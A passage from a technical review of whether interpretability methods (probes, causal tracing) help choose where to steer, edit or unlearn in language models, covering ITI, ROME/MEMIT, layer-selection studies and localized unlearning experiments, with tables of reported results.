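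They conclude that a successful edit, by itself, provides "little to no evidence" that the edited location encodes the behavior, and note that Hase and colleagues had reached a related conclusion about edits to facts. This conclusion is well supported, since one clear counterexample is enough to show that the inference is unsafe. Their remark that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable" is less well supported. All heads add to the same residual stream, so a model could rely on a few heads to tell truth from falsehood and still respond to steering at many others. Ablating the chosen heads would test this reliance more directly than steering them.

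### What speaks for the chosen heads

Even with the optimized edit, the heads chosen using the probes did slightly better than random ones on multiple-choice scores. These scores compare the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of answers, and a model can rank the true answer above the false ones without generating it. Wang and Veitch suggest that the chosen heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it generates, though they don't consider the result rigorous evidence for this.

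An earlier experiment is consistent with the multiple-choice result. In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) added a constant vector to a few heads, as ITI does, but trained the vector instead of computing it from averages. They also chose the heads differently, first training a scaling factor for every head and then keeping those with the largest factors. The table shows percent accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions with 3% of the heads edited.

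| Model | No edit | ITI | Trained edit, random heads | Trained edit, ITI's heads | Trained edit, LoFiT's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

The heads ITI selects score higher than random heads in all three models, by about 2 points in two of them and by more than 10 in Llama 2-7B. But the edit matters much more than the choice of heads. Random heads with a trained edit score 13 to 26 points higher than ITI's heads with ITI's edit.

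The advantage also depends on the task. On CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relationships, random heads beat ITI's heads by 1 to 3 points in every model. Choosing whole layers by probe accuracy was even riskier. With this method, Llama 2-13B scored only 31.5% on TruthfulQA, far below its score with random heads.

ITI's selection of heads is most useful when the only available edit is one that needs no training beyond the probes, because changing randomly chosen heads this way often has no effect. Avoiding further training mainly saves computation rather than data, since Yin and colleagues trained their edits on 500 examples or fewer.

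### Is the most readable layer the best one to steer?

Engineers still use probes to choose which attention heads to steer. *REAL* (2025) calls this "a widely adopted approach" and proposes replacing the probe with a learned encoder. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) ranks heads by a "Truth Score" and reuses a base model's ranking in models derived from it. For example, it uses the ranking from the language model Vicuna-7B in the image model LLaVA-1.5.

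Many other methods steer a whole layer, and several groups have tested probe accuracy as a guide to which layer to steer. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) took three models that accept text, audio and images and steered them toward emotions such as joy. They measured probe accuracy and the effect of steering at each layer, counting layers from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Most accurate probe | Strongest steering | Correlation across layers |
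|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Probe accuracy and steering effect peak 7 to 10 layers apart. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering toward joy at layer 27, where the probe was most accurate, had no more effect than adding a random direction. The paper's headline 26-fold gap compares steering this one layer with steering four layers together. Steering layer 18 alone was about seven times as effective as steering layer 27.

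The correlations are all positive, so probe accuracy has some value as a guide. They did not fall below 0.30, the preregistered threshold for a dissociation, but the gap between the peaks met a separate threshold. Wang and colleagues recommend steering between about 50% and 75% of the way through a model, but this advice is based on three models, and in MiniCPM-o even steering four layers together had no clear effect on joy.

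*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found a starker mismatch between probe accuracy and steering in Gemma-2-2B. A trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering the early layers did nothing. A probe can use any direction that separates the examples, but steering needs a direction that the rest of the model turns into the desired output. Billa therefore used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer, and checked whether the right token ranked first. For four of five kinds of task, such as arithmetic, steering at the layer where the right token ranked first most often achieved at least 99.7% of the best possible effect. For the fifth, geography, it achieved 0.1%. The method also requires the target behavior to correspond to a single token, so it can't be used for something like truthfulness in a long answer.

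Later layers can also undo an edit. *Stories in Space* (2026) picked layer 9 because probes worked well there, but steering that layer alone did not change the model's behavior. Probes at later layers showed that the effect disappeared after a few layers. It lasted to the output only when the researchers steered a range of layers.

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, steered speech recognition models to try to reduce errors for groups of speakers that the models transcribe poorly. How well a layer's probe accuracy predicted the benefit of steering there varied between setups. The rank correlation across layers was 0.004 for speaker sex in one model and 0.64 for age in another. Steering that changed a probe's classifications also did not always reduce errors. In one case, it raised the share of male speakers' clips that a probe classified as female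 from 8% to almost 100%, but the error rate rose slightly.

ITI uses the probe only to choose heads, because its developers found that the difference between averages steers better than the probe's own direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions ranging from a discriminant, which is built to separate the classes, to the difference between averages, while holding side effects on unrelated text constant. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

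### Measuring the effect of steering instead

The most direct alternative is to try steering at each layer and keep the best one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) scans all layers on validation data, then tests nine strengths at each of the nine layers around the best one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses one layer for detecting a behavior, based on how well detection works there, and a separate block of five layers for steering, based on the measured effect. Its scan uses one kind of direction, which the paper acknowledges slightly favors that direction in later comparisons. This is a milder version of ITI's problem, in which the location suits the edit that helped select it.

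A layer scan can also introduce bias if researchers choose the layer after seeing which one gives the result they hope to report. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models recover from steering, used the layer of Gemma-2-27B where recovery was more common, and it acknowledges this risk of bias.

Scans are expensive, so some researchers are looking for better proxies. *TopoSteer* (2026) tries to predict good layers from the geometry of the activations. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use a simple measure of how well the examples separate along the steering direction:

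$$d' = \frac{|m^+ - m^-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

Here $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the average positions of the two kinds of example along that direction, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are the variances of those positions. The score comes from the same activations as the steering vector, and this same overlap distorted the random baseline for ITI. The overlap is harmless here because Hundia and colleagues only want to predict where this edit will work and make no claim about where the model stores the behavior.

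They also checked the predictions against a full scan of 22 layers, for five behaviors in three models. In multiple-choice tests, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the top three layers and keeping the best gave 97%, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. When the models wrote free text, the top three layers gave 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the steering vector. The multiple-choice tests didn't include a comparison with three randomly chosen layers, so it's unclear how much of the 97% comes from $d'$ and how much from having three tries.

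## Causal tracing and the choice of which layer to edit

Unlike steering, model editing permanently changes a few weights so that the model gives a different answer. The engineer again has to choose a location. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 48 layers, each with an MLP that could be edited. ROME and MEMIT, two widely used editing methods, edit layers chosen with the help of causal tracing, which measures how much one internal state contributes to a correct answer.

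### Three runs of one prompt

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced facts with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They ran each prompt three times.

1. **Clean run.** Give the model the prompt and save the vector $h_i^l$ of every token $i$ after every layer $l$.
2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and usually answers wrongly.
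3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but replace one vector with its saved clean version and let the later layers continue from there.

If $P_*[o]$ is the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the corrupted run, the indirect effect of a state is

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^l}[o] - P_*[o]$$

For the Space Needle prompt, GPT-J (a model with 6 billion parameters) gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.50, the indirect effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the drop caused by the noise. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a grid of indirect effects.

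Meng and colleagues averaged these grids over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. A second, unexpected group of influential states appeared in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Restoring the strongest of these, the state after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points by itself. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

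Another experiment repeated the restoration with the MLPs frozen at their corrupted outputs. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one in a higher layer remained effective. The middle MLPs therefore seem to be needed to process the subject before attention carries the result to the end of the prompt.

These scores identify layers only roughly. The vector after layer 15 contains everything that the first 15 layers added to the residual stream, so a high score shows that useful information is present by then, but that information may have come from an earlier layer. A single MLP's output is usually too small to recover the answer, so researchers restore the MLP outputs of several neighboring layers together, often ten, which is more than a third of GPT-J's 28 layers.

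Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. They did not claim that each fact has its own layer.

### How ROME and MEMIT change the weights

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory. The input $k$, a list of neuron activations, serves as a key for the subject, and the output $Wk$ is a value that contains facts about the subject. To edit the model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes the following steps.

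1. Run the model on the subject after 50 short random texts, and average the neuron activations at the subject's last token to get the key $k_*$.
2. Search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the search discourages changes to the model's general idea of the subject.
3. Change the weights so that the key produces the new value:

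$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia, describes which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The output for any other key $k$ changes by $(k_*^\top C^{-1}k)/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$ times the change for $k_*$. If $C$ were the identity matrix and $k_*$ were (1, 0), the key (0, 1) would keep its old output, while (0.6, 0.8) would receive 60% of the change. An edit can therefore change the outputs for other subjects with similar keys.

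To measure such spillover, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts with paraphrases and similar subjects. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one on the edited prompt and on paraphrases, and the percentage in which the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
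|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well in all three columns. But the comparison varied the update rule, so it can't show how much of ROME's success came from its choice of layer.

MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over a range of neighboring layers chosen using causal tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) describes how MEMIT divides the change among them. MEMIT first finds the change needed in the residual stream at the last layer $L$ of the range. It then edits the layers from lowest to highest, and layer $l$ makes $1/(L-l+1)$ of the change still missing. With four layers, the first makes a quarter of the change,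 the second a third of the remainder, the third half of what is then left, and the fourth the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys and the missing change after each layer because every edit alters the inputs of the layers above.

### What Meng and colleagues had tested

The ROME paper checked whether tracing agreed with editing, while the HINT and ITI papers had no comparable check for their choices of regions and heads. It applied ROME at different combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL and averaged the results over facts. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, where both generalization to paraphrases and specificity peaked in the middle layers. Generalization was best at layer 18, close to layer 15, where the tracing effect had peaked.

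This is direct evidence that a middle layer is a good default for GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues drew from it the larger conclusion that they accurately understood where and how the model stores facts. If that were right, the strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer should help predict how well an edit to that fact works there, which averages over facts can't test.

### 652 facts, one at a time

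Hase and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to replace it at nine different layers from 1 to 28, including layer 6, ROME's default for this model. They measured success with a rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

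which is 0 if the edit leaves the probability of the new answer unchanged and 1 if the model becomes certain of it. For the tracing effect at a layer, they used the fraction of the lost probability that restoring five neighboring MLP outputs recovers, at whichever token works best.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer were slightly harder to replace by editing it. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to the results from all layers. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

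For the narrow goal of making GPT-J give the new answer, almost any layer was good enough. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. Much of the 94.7% explained variance therefore probably comes from the failure of edits at that layer.

Such high scores also leave little variation for tracing effects to explain, so a weak correlation on this measure alone would be only weak evidence against using tracing to choose a layer. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with scores for paraphrases and for similar subjects, with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, with other window sizes, and with a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. They also repeated the analysis using tracing effects from only the last subject token, which is the position ROME edits.

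### How averages can agree when individual facts do not

Many of the 652 facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J. Some of these effects peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Edits in layers 4 to 9 changed these facts too.

A made-up example with two facts shows why an average would not reveal this. Suppose editing works equally well for both facts at any given layer.

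| Layer | Tracing effect, fact A | Tracing effect, fact B | Average tracing effect | Rewrite score, both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 13 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

In the table, the layer alone predicts every rewrite score, and the tracing effects add no predictive information. Fact B has its strongest tracing effect at layer 13, but editing it works best at layer 5. At layer 5, fact A has four times the tracing effect of fact B, but the edit works no better. A plot of the average tracing effect and the rewrite score would still look like strong support for tracing, because both rank the layers in the same order.

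An average is still the right statistic for choosing one default layer for all facts, and Meng and colleagues' sweep supported that use. The sweep did not support choosing a layer separately for each fact, or the explanation that ROME succeeds because it writes to the place where the old fact was stored.

### Editing problems that resemble tracing

Perhaps replacing a fact is the wrong task for this comparison. Causal tracing measures how a model recovers a true answer from a damaged input, while ROME makes the model give a false answer to an intact input. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems that more closely resemble tracing. For a prompt about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is, the problems are as follows.

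| Editing problem | Input | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Normal prompt | Make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal prompt | Make the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run |
| Fact erasure | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" even more likely |
| Fact forcing | Prompt with noise on the subject | Make "Spain" likely |

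They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in success, leaving much more for tracing to explain than in the first experiment. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. This held even for the five-layer edits, which could cover exactly the layers restored in tracing.

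Tracing did best on fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about 3 points, compared with at most 1.5 elsewhere. This relationship was statistically significant, and it makes sense because fact forcing uses the same noisy input and target as tracing. Even in this case, an engineer would do better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer. The result for fact erasure also matters for unlearning, where engineers often localize information before trying to remove it.

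Hase and colleagues limit their conclusion to short English prompts about simple facts, to two models of at most 6 billion parameters, and to the localization and editing methods they tried. They still see value in causal tracing because it drew attention to the MLPs and to the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. They add that this evidence also consists of averages, and that a fact-by-fact analysis would be stronger.

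### Can an edit override a fact stored elsewhere?

An edit in layer 6 can change a fact whose tracing effect peaks in layer 18. Hase and colleagues suggest that this happens because the edit overrides what the other layers contribute. Many layers could store a fact, and some of them happen to do so.

ROME's procedure makes this plausible. The search for $v_*$ accepts any output that makes the model produce "Paris" after all the later layers have run. It can succeed by outweighing what those layers add for "Seattle" or by changing what they compute, without locating the old fact.

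The idea is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but the two papers draw on conflicting evidence. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that layers can be reordered with little effect on behavior, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Hase and colleagues therefore call their own hypothesis, which they did not test, surprising, since later layers should depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

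In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example that fits the override hypothesis. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL say that Elon Musk was born in Germany, and used the logit lens to see which words each layer's vector favored. In the original model, a word related to South Africa ("Cape") first appeared among the ten most likely at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced one birthplace with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

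Benz and colleagues used layer 17 because it is the default in EasyEdit, a popular library of editing methods. A causal trace of this prompt pointed to layer 7 instead, and an edit there gave similar results. This is only one fact in one model, but it is what one would expect from Hase and colleagues' data.

### One good layer for all facts

If the choice of layer matters but each fact's causal trace does not, an engineer may be able to edit every fact at the same layer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) tested this with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. The study edited each fact at every layer of three models and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset.

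Editing the same layer for every fact worked almost as well as editing the best layer for each one. On one question-answering dataset, GPT-2 XL produced the new answer with an accuracy of 0.999 using the single layer and 1.000 using the best layer for each fact. In five of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the difference was not statistically significant, and most of the other differences were small. The comparison also favors the best-layer results, because picking the best of dozens of attempts for each fact includes some lucky successes.

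WikiBio was the main exception. There the single layer chosen by trial scored 0.83 in GPT-2 XL and 0.85 in Gemma 3-12B, while the best layer for each fact scored 0.89 and 0.93. Choosing the layer by causal tracing gave only 0.69 and 0.68, which is 14 and 17 points below the single layer. So the choice of layer can matter a good deal more than it did for GPT-J's rewrite scores.

The best layer differs between models, so researchers still have to find it for each one. Datta and colleagues found that a layer chosen on one dataset usually works on others, so one scan per model may be enough. They also propose Layer Gradient Analysis, which avoids the scan. It computes gradients in each layer for the old answer and the new one, combines them into a score, and aggregates the scores over a sample of planned edits. They report that it selects better layers than causal tracing does, with less computation.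 This score is also a proxy, but they judged it by the success of actual edits at the layers it selects.

### Rewording a prompt can move the trace

An engineer choosing a layer for each fact would also need causal tracing to give the same result when the wording changes. Benz and colleagues tried several phrasings in GPT-2 XL and got different layers. For the Eiffel Tower, "is in the middle of" led to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and "remains the most iconic structure in" to layer 20. For the Space Needle, one phrasing led to layer 18 and two others to layer 14.

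These are a few hand-picked prompts, and Benz and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need a more thorough study. They also note that the traces tended to fall in the same general region. That agrees with Meng and colleagues' claim about the middle layers, but a method that edits a single layer needs a more exact location. An engineer who followed these traces would edit the same fact in three different places, depending on how the prompt was worded.

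### Diffusion models: close agreement in one, little in another

Park and Jo's study tested the method on masked diffusion models. These models start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. Park and Jo compared two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with two ordinary language models of similar size. In all four, causal tracing found the strongest early effects in the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token.

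They then used MEMIT to edit 500 facts at a time in every window of four neighboring layers. Across windows, the rank correlation between tracing effect and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect declined after the early-to-middle layers, but edits worked well over a much wider range of layers.

Inaccurate tracing probably didn't cause the mismatch. Park and Jo also measured each layer's role with gradients and by setting MLP outputs to zero. In Dream, both measures ranked the layers' roles in recalling a fact almost exactly as tracing did, each with a rank correlation of 0.98. In terms of the four links, tracing measures something the model uses, but an engineer still can't use that measurement to decide where to intervene.

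The 0.98 correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues either. It is between two curves averaged over facts, as in Meng and colleagues' work, and the facts used for tracing came from a different dataset than those used for editing. It therefore can't show whether a fact with a strong tracing effect at some layer is easier to edit there.

Tracing was not fully reliable for choosing which token to edit either. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the tracing effect was strongest at the subject's first token, but edits there succeeded for 62% of facts, compared with 91% at the last token.

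Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits rather than by causal tracing. They tried every window of layers on held-out facts and ranked the windows by success on the edited prompts and on paraphrases. The best windows were layers 1–4 in Llama 3, 7–10 in Qwen2.5, and 4–7 in both LLaDA and Dream. Dream's best window differed from Qwen2.5's even though Dream was initialized from Qwen2.5's weights.

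### Improvements that leave the layers alone

Some of the largest recent gains in editing have come from parts of the method other than the choice of layer. In LLaDA, MEMIT succeeded for 92% of facts when the new answer was one token long, but for only 27% when it was four tokens long. Park and Jo traced the failures to the search for $v_*$, which considered only a fully masked answer, even though the model passes through partly filled answers as it writes. With the edited layers unchanged, including partly filled answers in the search raised the success rate to 73%, while the same amount of extra computation without them reached 39%.

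*Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed only the matrix $C$, which specifies which existing keys to protect, by estimating it from text the model had generated instead of from Wikipedia. It tested this with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that restricts each weight change to directions that should not disturb a sample of existing knowledge. After 20,000 edits, Qwen3-8B still solved 79.9% of the problems in a school mathematics test, compared with 10.9% when $C$ came from Wikipedia. Both results are reasons not to credit the choice of layer with the whole method's success, though neither shows that the choice is unimportant.

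### Layers inherited from earlier work

Causal tracing is still used to choose which layers to edit. Datta and colleagues describe it in 2026 as a widely adopted standard. A year after Hase and colleagues first published their results, *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) traced relations, such as "is located in", instead of subjects, and used those traces to choose the fifth MLP layer for its edits.

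Researchers can also use a default layer without running a causal trace. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to edit moral judgments in GPT-2 XL at EasyEdit's default layer, and mentions that this makes causal tracing unnecessary. The default may have better support than a trace would give it. Benz and colleagues report that it is layer 17. If EasyEdit counts from zero, this is the 18th layer, where edits generalized best in Meng and colleagues' sweep across layers. But those edits changed facts about people, places and things. Meng and colleagues state that they had not investigated other kinds of learned beliefs, so their sweep doesn't show that the same layer is a good place to edit a moral judgment.

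Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, present causal tracing as the basis for the family of methods they test. They confirmed AlphaEdit's main editing results on the original three models, with success rates of about 99% after 2,000 CounterFact edits. On Gemma-2-2B, which was not in the original study, the rate was only 45%. They suspect the cause is a normalization step after Gemma's MLPs, which rescales whatever an edit adds. They also note that AlphaEdit's guarantee assumes the locating step has found the right place. They varied the model, the number of edits and the benchmarks, but not the layers, so their experiments don't show whether editing a different location would have helped.

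*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) successfully used MEMIT on layers 3 to 10 of the same model to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It edited one fact at a time instead of 2,000, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the normalization step evidently doesn't prevent every edit. The paper cites Hase and colleagues and lists the unreliability of causal tracing among the limitations of its method.

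Two of these 2026 studies, by Datta and colleagues and by Park and Jo, systematically compare edits at different layers and compare the results with causal tracing. Benz and colleagues compare two layers for a single fact.

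## Localization used to decide which weights to change in unlearning

Unlearning is more demanding than editing a fact because the old information should be gone afterwards, while editing only requires the model to give a new answer. An engineer might need to remove a private person's phone number, or instructions for breaking into computers. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) mentions the European Union's "right to be forgotten" as one source of demand. Retraining the model without the information would work, but it is far too expensive for a large model.

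Most unlearning methods therefore fine-tune the existing model. They use a forget set, with examples of the information to remove, and a retain set, with examples of what the model should keep. One simple method, gradient difference, minimizes

$$L = \lambda_r\, \text{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda_f\, \text{CE}(\text{forget})$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the minus sign means that training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. If training can change every weight, it often damages unrelated knowledge too.

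Localized unlearning adds a step to prevent this. It scores the weights by how strongly they seem to hold the unwanted information, then changes only the ones with the highest scores:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $m_i$ is 1 for selected weights and 0 for all others. If the scores are right, knowledge in the other weights should survive. The summary of Belinkov's talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* describes interventions on neurons that can "surgically remove sensitive information". *SIMU* (2025) lists ROME, which uses causal tracing, and methods that select weights or neurons by their gradients among the localization techniques behind this approach.

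Hase and colleagues proposed that edits can succeed away from the causal trace by overriding the information stored there. An override may be good enough for an edit, but in unlearning it leaves the private information in the model, which is a reason to think location matters more in unlearning. Suppose layer 6 adds 5 to a model's score for a phone number, and unlearning trains layer 20 to subtract 8. The model stops giving the phone number, but layer 6 still adds 5, so anything that weakens layer 20's subtraction can bring the phone number back.

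### Random weights against chosen ones

Lee and colleagues tested three localization methods on MLP value vectors, the neurons' fixed output vectors. The first, Activations, multiplies a neuron's activation on the forget set by the length of its value vector. MemFlex selects vectors whose gradient on the forget set is large and differs in direction from the gradient on the retain set. WAGLE estimates how much a weight contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for interfering with retained knowledge.

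The information to forget was 10% of TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Each method selected 10% of the value vectors, and the baseline selected 10% at random. The same unlearning objective, NPO, then lowered the probability of the answers in this forget set.

A method can look good at forgetting just because it has damaged the model more. To compare methods fairly, Lee and colleagues mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions, which produced models that had forgotten different amounts. Their first score is the area under the curve of retention against forgetting. The second is TOFU's measure of forgetting when the model's general usefulness has dropped to 95% of its original level. Higher is better for both.

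| Vectors changed | Llama 3.1-8B, area | Llama 3.1-8B, forgetting at 95% | OLMo 2-7B, area | OLMo 2-7B, forgetting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection did best in every column, though its lead over WAGLE in the first column is smaller than the variation between random draws. Lee and colleagues had adapted two of the methods, since WAGLE originally scores individual weights and MemFlex scores larger modules. They therefore also ran WAGLE in its original form, and it still did slightly worse than random selection. That form changes 80% of the weights, so it is hardly localized.

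Some newer methods may choose weights better. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) reports that its method, DEL, achieves better trade-offs between unlearning and accuracy than earlier work. Earlier methods may be easy to beat, however, since random selection did better than the three methods above.

### Unlearning in the right place, by construction

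The three methods might have failed only because they selected the wrong weights. Lee and colleagues therefore put the information into the model themselves, so that they knew which weights held it.

1. Fine-tune all of the model's weights on the retain set.
2. Choose a random 10% of the value vectors and train only those on the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set by changing either the same vectors or another random 10% that doesn't overlap with them.

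The table shows the area score for four unlearning objectives, averaged over five runs.

| Objective | Llama 3.1-8B, true vectors | Llama 3.1-8B, random vectors | OLMo 2-7B, true vectors | OLMo 2-7B, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

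The true vectors did better in four of these eight comparisons, and in five of the eight on the other score. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant (all p > 0.3), so perfect localization made no measurable difference.

All four objectives train the model through its final output or the output of one layer, which may be too indirect to benefit from the right location. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each MLP to reproduce its outputs from before the model saw the forget set. Changing the random vectors achieved this about as well as changing the true ones. They conclude that unlearning can succeed with many different sets of weights.

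They acknowledge that confining training to 10% of the value vectors is artificial, and that ordinary models may behave differently. Their two scores also measure only the unlearned model's outputs, with no attempt to recover the information, so overriding it in the wrong place could score as well as removing it.

### Changing the lookup instead of the answer

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the information stays hidden, and found that the choice of location did matter. Its main example is a model that completes "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". Earlier work had described two stages in this process. In the lookup stage, MLPs add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream at the athlete's name. In the extraction stage, later components pick out the sport and turn it into the next word.

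Causal tracing and related methods select components by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues call these methods output tracing and expected them to favor the extraction stage. If unlearning changes only that stage, the sport remains in the residual stream, and a question in another format may retrieve it by a different route. Changing the lookup MLPs should keep the sport from entering the residual stream.

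To find the lookup stage for athletes, Guo and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the sport and selected the layers where probe accuracy rose steeply. A steep rise is better evidence of where the model adds the information than high accuracy, which had been an unreliable guide for steering. CounterFact has too many different answers for such a probe. For those facts, they first found the components that write the answer directly, then selected the MLPs that contribute most to the answer through those components.

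They fine-tuned the selected components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to replace the old answers, changing the same number of weights for lookup, output tracing and random selection. To test whether the old answers were gone, they asked for them in a multiple-choice format. They also retrained the model on the true answers to half of the edited facts to see whether the true answers to the other half came back.

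Lookup edits were more robust in both tests and had fewer side effects. Edits chosen by output tracing often did no better than changing the whole model, and sometimes did worse. The advantage of lookup edits also held over training random MLPs or all MLPs, so it doesn't come merely from leaving the attention heads alone.

This doesn't directly contradict Lee and colleagues. They drew both their true and their random vectors from the whole model, without favoring either stage of the computation. Their experiment tests whether it helps to know which individual vectors hold a fact, while *Mechanistic Unlearning* tests whether it helps to know which stage to change.

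### LACUNA: personal data in known weights

Guo and colleagues could test whether lookup edits lasted, but they couldn't independently check that the selected layers held the facts. For an ordinary model, researchers can only compare one localization with another. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this circularity by choosing where the information would be stored before training the model on it. Lee and colleagues had done this too, but *LACUNA* chose individual weights and worked on a much larger scale.

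1. Take 1,200 synthetic people, each with details such as an email address and a driver's license number, and divide them into six groups.
2. Assign each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers.
3. Continue training a pretrained model on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text updates all the weights, while text about a person updates only the 5% that belong to that person's group.
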